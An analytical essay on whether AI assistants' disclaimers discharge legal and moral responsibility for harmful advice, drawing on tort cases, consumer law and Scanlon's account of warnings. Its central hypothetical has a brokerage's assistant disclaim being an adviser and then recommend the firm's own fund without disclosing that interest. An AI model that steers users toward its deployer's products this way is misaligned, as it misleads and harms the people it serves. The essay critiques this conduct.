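# Does an AI assistant's disclaimer discharge responsibility for harm to the people it advises?

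## What a disclaimer says and what responsibility it might remove

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them about rashes, tenancy disputes and pensions, and the answers often come with a disclaimer, which is a statement that the assistant is not an adviser, that it may be wrong, or that users should not rely on it. The same reply may then give what looks much like advice. When a user follows it and comes to harm, the companies behind the assistant can point to the disclaimer, and the dispute is then over how much responsibility it removes, and from whom.

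Figures on such harm are rough. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults in which 19 percent said they had lost more than 100 dollars by following a chatbot's financial advice. Pearl.com, a platform for professional services, ran the survey and stands to gain if people doubt chatbots. The respondents also judged for themselves what had caused their losses. The survey is therefore fair evidence that people act on this kind of advice, but it doesn't reliably show how often the advice was at fault.

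### Three kinds of disclaimer

The word "disclaimer" covers statements with quite different purposes. A *scope statement* names a role that the speaker does not take on. For example, Robinhood, an American brokerage app, offers paying subscribers an assistant called Cortex, and its disclosure to them includes the line "Assistant is not an investment advisor and does not provide investment advice". This is a claim about the firm's relationship with the customer, not about the quality of its assistant's answers.

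A *warning* names a danger and tells the user how to avoid it. In a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Your AI sycophant will see you now*, Bryan Rotella, an attorney who works on AI governance, gives the usual wording: "AI can make mistakes. Please double-check responses." He objects that users learn from this that the product might be wrong but never learn what it is not. He wants a scope statement on the screen before the conversation begins. The distinction between a warning and a scope statement is a good one, but Rotella exaggerates when he writes that AI carries none of the disclaimers that tax preparers and nutritionists must give. Robinhood has an explicit scope statement, but puts it in a legal document rather than on the screen.

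An *exclusion clause* is a contract term that denies or caps liability for harm. Robinhood's disclosure also includes one, under which the firm "will not be liable for indirect, incidental, special, consequential, exemplary, or punitive damages", with investment losses among the listed examples.

A disclaimer's placement also matters because it affects who sees it and when. Some disclaimers appear in the reply itself. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of health answers from 41 models, counted statements that the model was not qualified to give medical recommendations separately from advice to consult a professional. It found the first in 11 percent of 35,055 responses and the second in 85 percent. A referral is weaker than a scope statement because it tells the user where to go next without denying that the rest of the reply was advice.

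Other disclaimers are part of the interface around the reply. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper on unfair and deceptive practices involving AI, cites a Microsoft healthcare agent that shows users a notice that the message "does not provide or replace professional medical advice". The rest are in the terms of use, the contract that users accept by using the product, which is also where exclusion clauses usually appear. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), which compares several providers' terms, found that providers differ in how frankly they admit error and how tightly they limit what a user can recover.

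### The saver and the sector fund

Suppose a brokerage puts an assistant in its app, using a model that another company developed. A saver asks the assistant what to do with her money. Its reply begins "I am not a financial adviser". It then asks her age and how much she has saved, and recommends that she move 80,000 dollars into a fund that holds shares from only one industry. The brokerage sells that fund. She does as the assistant recommends, the fund falls 30 percent, and she loses 24,000 dollars.

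After its opening disclaimer, the assistant takes in the facts of a particular person's situation and recommends what that person should do. This *advisory conduct* conflicts with the disclaimer, which makes the case difficult.

Most of the technology already exists. Robinhood's Cortex draws on the customer's account and portfolio, and when a customer asks for a trade, it can fill in an order ticket, which the customer must confirm. Before its release, Axios' *Robinhood bets on the future of retail investing* (2025) described the product as a way to chat through trading ideas and place orders. By June 2026 more than a million retail investors had used it, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood brings AI-powered Cortex to RIAs on TradePMR* (2026). The invented case goes further than Robinhood's documents, in which the firm denies that Cortex makes recommendations and does not describe steering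 customers towards its own funds.

The assistant answers the saver, but it also serves the brokerage, which sells the fund and so has a commercial reason to want that answer. Mukhopadhyay, in *AI for financial advice*, an article for the Indian newspaper Mint, warns that some apps may promote products that earn them commissions. He adds that registered advisers in India must disclose their conflicts of interest, while an ordinary chatbot offers no comparable accountability. The disclaimer "I am not a financial adviser" doesn't disclose the brokerage's interest. It may even mislead the saver a little, because someone who reads it could easily assume that nobody is trying to sell her anything.

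### Who could answer for the loss

The *developer* is the company that trains the model and publishes the rules for its behaviour. Its choices affect how readily the model gives personal recommendations. The *deployer* is the company that offers the model to users in its own product. Here that is the brokerage, which chose to place an assistant beside customers' accounts and the brokerage's own funds. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The *user* is the customer who confirmed the order.

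The saver cannot sue the assistant, so the responsibility must fall on someone else. A defendant has to be a legal person, meaning a human being or a body such as a company, and AI systems are not. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement on liability for AI harms under English law starts from this premise, as the law firm Freshfields explains.

Legislators could change this. Lawrence Solum, a legal scholar interviewed by Kaste (2026) for the NPR report *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*, thinks the law could recognise AI systems as limited-purpose persons, able to sue and be sued, as soon as someone wanted it to. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* sets out a proposal to impose legal duties on AI agents even if they have no legal rights. Neither idea would help the saver much unless the assistant had its own money.

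The assistant's lack of legal status also makes it harder for the saver to show that the brokerage is liable. If a human employee had carelessly given her the same recommendation, the brokerage could have been liable for the employee's carelessness. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a summary of the taskforce's work, explains that this kind of liability does not cover an AI tool, because the tool is not a person whose wrongs an employer could answer for. The taskforce suggests looking instead for careless human decisions in design, testing and deployment. So the saver would need to find out how the brokerage set the assistant up, which is much harder than finding out what the assistant told her.

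In its draft statement, the taskforce took the view that in many commercial situations the chain of contracts between the companies that supply and use the AI will matter most in deciding liability, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. The brokerage and the developer may have agreed who bears a loss like this one, but the saver had no say in that agreement and has probably never seen it.

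### Duty, breach, causation and reliance

Suppose the saver sues for negligence, the branch of law that deals with careless harm. The Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) lists the questions a court is likely to ask about a chatbot's answer: whether it was accurate, whether it was reasonable to rely on it, whether the business took reasonable care, and whether loss resulted. The court would first have to decide whether the business owed her a duty of care.

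A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person or class of people. Drivers clearly owe one to other road users, but whether a chatbot's provider owes one to its users is far less settled. Wong writes in *Chatbots duty of care* that the question appears "entirely open" in English law, though he thinks the answer is probably yes. The kind of harm also matters. American courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims over purely economic loss than over injury or damaged property, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). The saver lost only money, so she starts from a weaker position than a patient whom an assistant told to take the wrong dose.

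*Breach* is a failure to take the care that the duty requires. The fall in the fund's price does not prove a breach, since clients of careful advisers also lose money. Her better complaint is that the assistant recommended one industry after asking her two questions. A human adviser can ask about facts that a short prompt can leave out and that would change the answer. Mukhopadhyay's examples are a home loan, a parent's medical bills and an unstable job.

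*Causation* means that the breach produced the loss. The usual test is whether the loss would have happened anyway. If the saver had already decided to buy the fund, the recommendation did not cause her loss. If she would otherwise have put the 80,000 dollars into a broader fund that fell 10 percent, she would still have lost 8,000 dollars, and the recommendation cost her the other 16,000.

*Reasonable reliance* means acting on information or advice where an ordinary person in the same position would have done so. The deployer has a good deal of control over this because, as Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out, the organisation decides where the chatbot appears, whether users must log in, how much branding surrounds it and which account data it can reach. A tool on a public page that looks up office hours invites less trust than an assistant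 inside a customer's own account that addresses her by name. The disclaimer is one feature of that setting, and *Algorithmic UDAP* questions whether it prevents reasonable reliance in places where consumers expect authoritative advice. The saver was discussing her own savings in her brokerage's app, one of the places where people are most likely to expect such advice from a chatbot.

### What the disclaimer could remove

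"Responsibility" can mean a legal duty of care, liability to pay, a share of the blame, or a moral duty to advise with care. A disclaimer might remove one of these and leave the others, depending largely on the point at which it takes effect.

A disclaimer might *prevent a duty from arising*, which is the natural purpose of a scope statement. If the law imposes a duty on advisers because they have taken on the job of advising, then a speaker who turns the job down at the outset may owe no duty. Without a duty there can be no breach, however carelessly anyone built the assistant. But a court would first have to decide which statements define the job. Wong expects English courts to avoid two extremes: counting only the provider's contract terms and fixed warnings, and counting everything the chatbot produces, including the advice.

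A disclaimer might *satisfy a duty* that does exist. A shop that puts a sign on a wet floor still owes its customers care, and the sign is part of how it takes that care. A warning from an AI company could work the same way, but only if it is good enough to keep people safe, and general warnings are weak in this respect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) observes that disclaimers and labels alert users that any response may need checking without specifying which ones do. Robinhood, for example, tells customers to "verify before acting". The saver could have verified the fund's price history in a minute or two, but she had no simple way to check whether a single industry was a sensible place to put her savings, which was what she had asked.

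A disclaimer might instead *bar a claim after a breach*. Here the company owed a duty, failed in it and caused the loss, but under the contract it owes little or nothing. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) limit the company's total liability to the greater of 100 dollars or what the user paid for the service over the previous twelve months, so far as the law allows. For someone who pays 20 dollars a month, the cap is 240 dollars, and under a cap like that the saver would recover one percent of her loss. The company would still have breached its duty, and a regulator or a newspaper could investigate.

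The kind of disclaimer does not always determine which of these effects it has. Mead (2007), in *Exploring Liability Caps and Limitations, Exclusions of Categories of Loss*, notes that an exclusion clause may excuse a party from the consequences of a breach or reduce the duty itself, while a cap only limits the sum payable. Two clauses that look similar to a customer can therefore affect her legal position differently.

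A disclaimer can also shift part of the blame to the user without clearing the company. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), thinks people bear "some level of responsibility" for understanding that the machine is not their lawyer, doctor or financial adviser. In some legal systems, a court can reduce damages by the user's share of the fault. If it put a quarter of the fault on the saver for ignoring the opening disclaimer, she would recover 18,000 dollars instead of 24,000.

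The moral duty is the hardest for a disclaimer to remove. A friend who is good with money might say "I'm no adviser", ask about your savings, tell you to put 80,000 dollars into one fund, and not mention the commission they earn on it. The disclaimer reasonably lowers your expectations of the friend's expertise, but it doesn't excuse the silence about the commission, and neither would a court's refusal to award you damages.

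People disagree about how cases like the saver's should be decided. One view is that a clearly stated limit gave her what she needed to protect herself, and so fairly moved the risk to her. Another is that a company whose product collects a person's facts and tells her what to do with her savings is giving advice, whatever disclaimer comes first. A different objection comes from product safety law: a company able to build a safer assistant at reasonable cost should have built it, and a warning is no substitute. Developers also take a position through the rules they publish on when their models should give personal advice and how they should present its limits.

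## The case that a stated limit fairly shifts the risk to the user

An adult who knows a source's limits and acts on its answer anyway has knowingly taken a risk. If things go badly, she can't fairly blame someone who was honest with her at the start. Most people already accept this in daily life. If a woman asks a neighbour about her cough, hears "I'm no doctor, but it sounds like a cold", and stays at home with what turns out to be pneumonia, few people would say the neighbour owes her anything.

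A rule that made the neighbour pay would also be a little insulting to the person with the cough, because it would treat her as unable to decide whose opinion to act on. It would leave her worse off in practice too, since sensible neighbours would stop answering. So people who defend disclaimers can care about those who get hurt and still say that an adult should be free to prefer a cheap, rough answer to an expensive, careful one.

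People who apply this argument to AI mostly discuss legal strategy. In October 2025 OpenAI changed its terms to bar users from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The lawyer Brenda Leong told Bloomberg Government that the company intends to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it can, on the basis that "You use this at your own risk". Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, presented the limit as a fact about the product: "ChatGPT has never been a substitute for professional advice". Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, thinks such wording makes malpractice claims harder, because such claims require some kind of agreement to give legal advice. Courts have also given some weight to the idea that a stated limit shifts risk to the user, for instance in the defamation case Walters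 v. OpenAI.

Oliver Roberts, another lawyer in the same report, doubts that the new terms will be enough, but he also thinks that OpenAI could countersue a user for breaking them. A countersuit goes well beyond the argument about consent, because a person who takes a risk bears her own loss but owes the other side nothing more. ChatGPT also still drafts contracts for people who ask, despite the ban, and a company that keeps supplying what its terms forbid will struggle to argue that only the user broke the agreement.

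### What has to be true for the argument to work

The neighbour's case is easy because the woman heard and understood the disclaimer, it was true, and she could have gone to a doctor instead. Each of these conditions supports a different part of the argument, and that part fails if the condition is missing.

A user who never received the disclaimer didn't choose to accept the risk. A Robinhood customer who has never opened the legal document containing the company's scope statement hasn't weighed and accepted the risk either. The company can still say that she should have read it, but accusing her of carelessness doesn't show that she consented.

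Misunderstanding is harder to spot. Suppose the saver reads "I am not a financial adviser" and takes it to mean that the assistant has no licence, much like a retired accountant. She has then accepted the risk of advice from a knowledgeable amateur, but not the risk that the assistant recommended one industry without considering whether that suited her, because she never thought of that possibility. Consent covers the risk a person had in mind, or one close to it. Only evidence about users can show how common this misreading is.

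The disclaimer also has to be true. "I am not a financial adviser" is true in the sense that the assistant holds no licence, but it is doubtful because the assistant does what advisers do. If a disclaimer is false, the company cannot rely on the saver's consent. It has also misdescribed its product, and she may have a separate complaint about that. The brokerage's silence about its own interest in the fund raises much the same problem.

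Someone with no other source of advice is in a different position. She may have understood and believed the disclaimer, and gone ahead because she couldn't afford a human adviser or because the only clinic was shut. Her decision may have been sensible, but it doesn't show that the terms were fair, since people often accept bad terms when nobody offers them better ones.

Even when a disclaimer leaves nothing out, the user accepts only the risks that come with what it describes. A customer at a training salon accepts the risk of a crooked fringe but not of a scalp burnt by undiluted bleach, and few people would think a sign about student hairdressers changed that.

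### Why a warning counts at all

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave an influential account of what a warning does. In his example, a city has to move hazardous waste away from a residential area because leaving it there would be more dangerous in the long run, but moving it will release some into the air. The officials take care over the removal, fence off the area and warn residents to keep away. One resident hears the warning, goes to look out of curiosity, and is harmed. Scanlon asks whether she has a complaint against the city.

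Scanlon thinks she has no valid complaint, provided that the officials did enough. On his account, it matters more that she had the choice, under good enough conditions, than that she made it. He therefore rejects what he calls the Forfeiture View, in which the basic explanation is that she gave up her right to complain by choosing to go. The warning gave every resident a valuable and easy way to stay safe. Together with the fences and the careful removal, it meant that nobody could reasonably object to the city's policy.

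He calls this the value of choice, and it has several sources. A diner who picks from a menu is more likely to get something she enjoys. A husband choosing an anniversary present wants it to come from him, even if a shop assistant would choose better. Adults who never get to decide for themselves will reasonably conclude that others think them incompetent, which was the insult in the neighbour case. All of this value depends on the conditions of the choice, so a menu in a language the diner can't read is not worth much to her.

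Whoever gives the warning must have a good enough reason for creating the danger, which the city had. They must also reduce the danger by other means where the cost is reasonable, so the officials can't simply put up posters and start digging. The warning must reach people in time and in terms they can act on, and people must be able to obey it without undue hardship. It is fair to ask them to stay indoors for an afternoon, but usually not to move out for a year.

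Scanlon's account helps AI companies in the case of a user who skipped the disclaimer. The Forfeiture View can't explain why she should bear the loss, because she never knowingly chose the risk, but on Scanlon's account she may have had the same valuable opportunity as everyone else. However, a company can't rely on the user's choice alone, because it arranged much of the setting in which she chose.

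The brokerage has a decent reason to offer an assistant, since many people want plain answers about money and some errors are unavoidable. That reason justifies explaining what a sector fund is, but it is a much weaker justification for personally recommending the brokerage's own fund. An obvious safeguard would have been to stop the assistant from naming products after two questions.

Scanlon also separates this question from blame. A resident who runs through the fence after a lost dog deserves no criticism, yet she may have no claim on the city. The saver who trusted her brokerage's app may be just as blameless, but that alone doesn't settle who should bear the 24,000-dollar loss.

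### Hedley Byrne and the bank's reference

The best legal support for the argument comes from Hedley Byrne v Heller, which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in 1963. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, had booked advertising for a client, Easipower, on terms that made the agency itself liable for the cost, and it wanted to know whether Easipower could pay. As *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* recounts, it asked its own bank, National Provincial, to obtain a credit reference. National Provincial telephoned Easipower's bank, Heller, and said that it was asking without responsibility on Heller's part. Heller gave favourable references, also "without responsibility". Easipower later went into liquidation. Hedley Byrne lost 17,000 pounds, according to Fitzgerald (1965), in *Liability in Negligence for Statement*.

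The trial judge thought Heller had been careless. But earlier decisions bound him to hold that a careless statement created no liability for a loss like this one without a contract or a fiduciary relationship (one of special trust, such as a solicitor's with a client). The Lords changed that rule, holding that a person with a special skill who undertakes to use it for someone who relies on it can owe a duty of care without a contract. Heller still won because, as Fitzgerald explains, all the judges relied on the disclaimer to find that no duty had arisen.

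Lord Reid, quoted in Estates Gazette's *Smith v Eric S Bush (a firm)*, said that a reasonable person who knows that someone is trusting his judgment has three choices. He can decline to answer, answer with "a clear qualification that he accepted no responsibility for it", or answer without one, in which case he has accepted some responsibility for taking care. Lord Devlin, quoted in *Banker’s Liability for Negligent Reference*, described this responsibility as "voluntarily accepted or undertaken", and a scope statement relies on the same idea.

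Hedley Byrne is a weaker precedent for AI companies than it looks, though. Fitzgerald notes that Lords Reid, Morris and Hodson doubted whether a banker who gave a brief reference owed anything beyond honesty, even without a disclaimer. The parties were also well matched. Advertising agents know what a bank means by "without responsibility", their own bank had asked on those terms, and they could have refused to book the space until Easipower paid, so the case met every condition of the consent argument. And Heller gave a short opinion about a third party, which is very different from asking someone her age and telling her where to put her savings.

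Not all judges agree that this kind of duty comes from an undertaking. In a 1970 case about a careless search of a land register, Lord Denning based it instead on the fact that the speaker knows, or ought to know, that others will act on the statement, and a disclaimer doesn't change what the speaker knows.

A case from the same year is closer to the disclaimer "I am not a financial adviser". The insurer Mutual Life had given a man called Evatt wrong information about an associated company's finances. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, held by a majority that on the facts he alleged the insurer owed him only an honest answer. According to the summary in vLex's *Mutual Life and Citizens' Assurance Company Ltd v Evatt*, this was because the insurer's business did not include investment advice and it had not claimed the skill to give any. Lords Reid and Morris, who had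 both sat in Hedley Byrne, dissented, and later English judges have tended to prefer their view. Even the majority's reasoning would apply poorly to a brokerage, because investments are its business.

### Smith v Eric S Bush and the test of reasonableness

Jean Smith wanted to buy a modest house in Norwich. She applied to the Abbey National building society for a mortgage and paid it 36.89 pounds for an inspection. The society sent a firm of surveyors, Eric S Bush, who reported that the house needed no essential repairs. It gave Smith a copy of the report, which carried a disclaimer in red lettering of any liability for its accuracy. She bought the house for 18,000 pounds without getting her own survey. The surveyor had noticed that the first-floor chimney breasts were missing, but he hadn't checked whether the chimneys above them were supported. They weren't, and about eighteen months later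 part of one fell through her bedroom ceiling.

Lord Griffiths accepted that this disclaimer was prominent and clear, and that it would have worked under the common law of Hedley Byrne. But the Lords held in 1989 that it failed under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. Section 2 of the Act bars anyone acting in the course of business from excluding liability for death or personal injury that their negligence causes. For other kinds of loss, an exclusion is effective only if the party relying on it proves that it is reasonable.

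The Lords decided a second appeal at the same time. Mr and Mrs Harris bought a house for 9,000 pounds with a council mortgage. They had first signed a form in which the council accepted no responsibility for the condition of the property and advised them, for their own protection, to hire their own surveyor. They never saw the valuation report. Three years later one builder quoted 13,000 pounds to make the house safe, and another thought the work too dangerous to quote for.

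In the Harrises' case, the Court of Appeal reasoned that the council's disclaimer had stopped any duty from arising, so there was no liability to exclude and the Act did not apply. Lord Templeman replied that this reading "would emasculate the Act". Lord Griffiths replaced it with a "but for" test, under which the court first asks whether there would have been a duty but for the notice. If so, the notice must be reasonable. A company therefore gains little in an English court by using a scope statement such as "we do not give advice" instead of "we are not liable for careless advice", if the rest of its conduct would have created a duty.

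Lord Griffiths listed four questions a court should always consider when deciding whether a disclaimer is reasonable. They apply fairly easily to the saver's case.

| Lord Griffiths's question | Mrs Smith's valuation | The saver's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the parties have equal bargaining power? | No. She had no effective power to object to the disclaimer. | No. She can accept the app's terms or leave. |
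| Could she practicably have got advice elsewhere, given the cost and time? | Only by paying twice, and buyers of cheap houses are often short of money. | Probably, since she has 80,000 dollars, though a human adviser would charge her. |
| How difficult was the task? | Easy for a competent surveyor. | Predicting the fund's price is hard. Noticing that one industry is a risky place for her savings is easy. |
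| Who could bear the loss, and with what consequences? | The surveyor was likely to have insurance. The buyer could face ruin. | The brokerage could bear 24,000 dollars more easily, but the same fault might affect thousands of customers. |

On these questions the brokerage would probably lose, although its case is better than the surveyors' was. The saver had more money to spend on other advice than Mrs Smith did. The brokerage also faces a larger potential liability, because an assistant that gives the same bad recommendation to 10,000 savers could cost them $240 million in total, whereas a careless survey harms one buyer. Lord Griffiths said that excluding or capping liability might be reasonable where enormous sums turn on the advice and the adviser couldn't get adequate insurance. He had one very large transaction in mind, but a brokerage could try to extend his reasoning to many small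 ones.

The valuers' barrister made an almost pure consent argument, saying that the exclusion was clear, the building society repeated it, and buyers' own solicitors should have told them to get a survey. Lord Templeman did not deny that buyers had seen the warning, but he replied that valuers knew 90 percent of buyers relied on the mortgage valuation anyway, and that many could not afford a second one. The argument therefore failed mainly because many buyers had no realistic alternative. That should worry companies that rely on telling users to "consult a professional", because the Harrises' form had included the same kind of advice.

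By then, Abbey National had begun to offer buyers either a valuation without liability or a report for which the valuer accepted a duty of care. The report involved no extra work but cost 100 pounds more for a 20,000-pound house, and few buyers took it. A defender of consent could say that they had a real choice and preferred to save the money. Lord Templeman put the extra fees at about 150 million pounds a year, for nothing but the acceptance of a duty. On Scanlon's account the price matters, because a safe option that costs too much adds little to the value of the choice. An AI company could sell a similar upgrade, and its consent argument would be stronger if the price were close to the real cost of the risk.

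The Lords limited their decision to ordinary homes and left open whether it applied to industrial property or very expensive houses. Estates Gazette reported a later case in which the court upheld a valuer's disclaimer against a commercial lender because both sides could protect their own interests. A hedge fund that used the brokerage's assistant would therefore have a much weaker claim than the saver.

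Section 2(3) of Britain's 1977 Act also addresses the consent argument by providing that knowing of an exclusion, or agreeing to it, does not by itself show that a person voluntarily accepted the risk. The Consumer Rights Act 2015, which now governs exclusions for consumers, keeps that provision and the bar on excluding liability for negligently caused death or injury, and it tests other exclusions for fairness. A patient who took the wrong dose on an assistant's advice would still have to prove negligence, but if she did, no disclaimer could defeat her claim.

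### Publishing, advising and selling software

American licensing law distinguishes between publishing information and advising a person, and that distinction may suit AI companies better. Christopher Lowe published investment newsletters. After he was convicted of offences that included taking a client's money, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, revoked his firm's registration as an investment adviser. He kept publishing, and the SEC sued to stop him.

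The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications with a general and regular circulation. In Lowe v. SEC (1985), the Supreme Court ruled for Lowe, holding that his newsletters fell within that exclusion as long as his communications with subscribers remained "entirely impersonal". Three justices reached the same result on free speech grounds. Justice White wrote for them that someone practises a profession when he takes a client's affairs "personally in hand" and exercises judgment in light of that client's needs.

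An assistant that explains sector funds in the same way to everyone who asks is much like a newsletter. Once it asks the saver her age and how much she has, it looks more like the adviser White described. The majority also took a genuine publication to be one that offers disinterested commentary, not a tout's promotional material, which is a problem for this brokerage because it sells the fund. Besides, the case was about who needs to register, so it doesn't decide who pays for careless advice, and any disclaimers Lowe used played no part in the result.

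In Texas, by contrast, a disclaimer alone can decide whether a product counts as the unlicensed practice of law. Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and helped them fill in wills, leases and other forms. The program included a notice that it could not provide information specific to a user's situation. In January 1999 a federal judge nevertheless held that selling it amounted to practising law without a licence, and banned its sale in the state. Within months, the Texas legislature changed the definition of the practice of law to exclude books, forms, computer software and similar products that "clearly and conspicuously state that the products are not a substitute" for an attorney's advice. A federal appeals court then set the ban aside.

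This statute is about as close as the law gets to the simplest form of the consent argument. Nobody has to show that the user understood the statement or could have afforded a lawyer. An AI assistant is software, so the statute may well cover it, but the legislators of 1999 had form-filling programs in mind, and a court might hesitate to apply it to a program that argues a particular person's dispute. The statement must also be conspicuous, so a sentence deep in the terms of use does not qualify. LegalZoom, which prepares legal documents online, puts a very similar statement in the first line of its terms, Bloomberg Government reports.

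But the Texas exemption only means that the seller isn't practising law. A user who lost her home because of a badly drafted form could still sue for negligence. The exemption doesn't apply to the saver's case, which is about investments.

### The saver's choice

The saver received the disclaimer at the start of the reply, and there is no reason to think she misread it. The rest of the conversation weakens the argument that she consented, because the assistant then did what it had just denied doing, and the brokerage did not mention that it sold the fund. She accepted some risk, perhaps the risk that a reasonable suggestion would turn out badly, but it's hard to see how she accepted the risk of a poor suggestion from a seller with a stake in it.

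Wong writes that if a person offered detailed legal or medical advice for a fee, it would be odd for a general disclaimer to reduce her duty to nothing. But he also suggests that a company that markets an "intelligent assistant" may be promising the standard of a human secretary, and few people would expect a secretary to pick their investments. If the brokerage had advertised its assistant only as a way to find documents and check balances, the saver's reliance on it would look less reasonable.

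The brokerage's position becomes strong if the facts change further. Suppose that before the conversation starts, the brokerage tells her on screen that the assistant can't judge whether an investment suits her, that the brokerage earns money on its own funds, and that a human adviser will look at her plans for free. The assistant then explains what a sector fund is, shows her that such funds have lost 30 percent in bad years, and recommends nothing. She has been investing for twenty years, and she buys the fund. When it falls, the loss is fairly hers. But the brokerage would hardly need the sentence "I am not a financial adviser", because its assistant would not have acted as one.

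## The case that advisory conduct overrides the disclaimer

The argument from consent is based on what the user heard before she acted, while the opposing argument is based on what the company's product did after the disclaimer. Suppose a man on a ski slope tells a beginner that he isn't an instructor, then studies how she stands, chooses a run for her and skis just ahead, calling out each turn. The run is far too steep and she breaks her leg. His disclaimer is a poor answer to her complaint, because he kept calling out turns when he knew she was following them.

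The argument has three steps:

1. A person becomes responsible for advice by inviting someone to rely on it.
2. People can invite reliance by what they do as well as by what they say, for instance by asking about someone's circumstances and then recommending a course of action.
3. A speaker who keeps inviting reliance by conduct can't cancel the invitation with a label.

If all three are right, the label fails whenever the conduct is advisory.

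Both sides can accept the first step. If a train passenger overhears a stranger praising a share and buys it, the stranger owes her nothing, because he never invited her to rely on him. The second step also matches ordinary life, where people often take on a job without announcing it, and most of the disagreement is about the third step.

As it stands, the third step is too broad. The neighbour who said "I'm no doctor, but it sounds like a cold" also listened to one person's symptoms and, in effect, told her what to do. If every label failed once conduct became advisory, he would be answerable for her pneumonia. But his label fits his conduct, since he offered a layman's guess and described it as one. The man on the slope could claim that his label fits too, if he meant only that he had no certificate. The beginner would then have accepted an amateur's teaching, but a careful amateur wouldn't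 take a beginner down a run like that.

A more defensible conclusion is that a disclaimer has no effect where it contradicts the assistant's conduct, and otherwise helps determine how far the listener could fairly rely on the assistant. It may lower the standard of care without removing the duty. On this view, the assistant didn't need a professional analyst's knowledge of the industry, but the saver can still complain that it asked only two questions, because a sensible friend with no training would have asked more.

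### Protestatio facto contraria

Lawyers in the civil-law tradition, which covers most of continental Europe, have a maxim for this kind of contradiction. *Protestatio facto contraria non valet* means that a protest contrary to one's own conduct has no effect.

Teachers often use a case about a Hamburg car park to illustrate how conduct can override a disclaimer. The city had turned a public market square into paid parking at half a Deutschmark an hour. According to the legal website Conflict of Laws, a lawyer who disagreed with the charge parked there, protested loudly and left without paying. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1956 that there was still a "factual contract". It reasoned that in a modern mass society, people can enter contracts for things like gas, electricity or parking without meaning to, or even against their will.

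That reasoning goes further than the maxim because it makes the driver's intentions irrelevant, whereas the maxim is a way of interpreting someone whose words and actions conflict. Karl Larenz, one of the two professors whose theory the court had adopted, later gave it up.

Eight years later, BGH (1964), named after the court's German initials, applied the maxim itself to a dispute over a bus station. A bus company knew from using the station in 1956 that the owner charged a fee. When its buses started using the station again in August 1959, the company insisted that it wanted only the free use open to the general public and had never agreed to pay. It also gave notice to end any contract that might exist, but its buses kept using the station. The judges did not decide whether the factual contract theory was correct. They held that if good faith and general practice allow only one understanding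 of a person's conduct, a court can ignore his verbal denial: "His words are contradicted by his acts". The notice to end the contract failed for the same reason.

Like the bus company, the brokerage wants the benefit of an activity (customers acting on its assistant's recommendations) without the obligations that usually come with it. The comparison has two weak points. First, the bus company was trying to avoid a known charge, so the court only had to make it pay that charge. Careless recommendations have no set charge, so a court would still have to work out what the brokerage owed. Second, the conduct must have only one reasonable meaning. Driving into a paid bus station easily meets that condition, but a chat often doesn't. "Many people your age hold broad funds" could be information or a hint, while a reply that names a fund and an amount is much less ambiguous.

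German courts have also applied a conduct test to investment advice. In a 1993 case about Australian bonds, the Federal Court of Justice held that a contract for advice can arise when a customer approaches a bank about investing money and the bank starts to advise, even if neither mentions a contract. The bank then has to give advice that suits both the customer and the investment.

### One conversation in a lawyer's office

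American courts have most often faced this question in cases about lawyers, who talk to many people they never formally take on as clients. The leading example is the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980).

In August 1971 John Togstad went into hospital with severe headaches caused by a weakness in an artery wall. A surgeon fitted a clamp to an artery in his neck to close it gradually over several days. Two days later, when the clamp was half closed, a nurse found that he couldn't speak or move. He never regained his speech and remained severely paralysed in his right arm and leg.

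About 14 months later his wife, Joan, went to see a lawyer called Jerre Miller, whom she had never met. They talked for between 45 minutes and an hour while he took notes and asked questions. By her account, he then said he didn't think they had a case, but would discuss it with his partner. She understood that he would call if he changed his mind. He didn't call, so she let the matter drop. She consulted another lawyer a year later. By then, the two-year limit for suing the surgeon had apparently passed.

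Miller hadn't charged Joan Togstad or discussed a fee, but the jury found that she had been his client, that he had been negligent, and that the Togstads would otherwise have won their case against the surgeon. It awarded $610,500 to John and $39,000 to Joan, and the state's highest court upheld both sums. The court quoted a test under which an attorney-client relationship arises when someone seeks and receives legal advice "in circumstances in which a reasonable person would rely on such advice". The Minnesota State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics* (2015) still gave this as the basic answer 35 years later.

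Togstad is good authority for the first two steps of the argument. A single unpaid conversation was enough, so a company can't escape responsibility merely because its assistant is free or the user asked only one question. The case is weaker support for the third step, because the two sides disagreed about whether Miller had given a disclaimer. He testified that he had told Mrs. Togstad he was giving only his opinion, encouraged her to ask another lawyer promptly if she wanted a second view, and said that his firm wasn't expert in medical malpractice. She denied that he had urged her to see another lawyer or mentioned his lack of expertise. Because the jury had found for her, the appeal court had to assume that her account was true, and it treated the missing qualifications as part of the reason she could rely on him. A defender of disclaimers can therefore cite the case too, since Miller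 might well have won if the jury had believed him.

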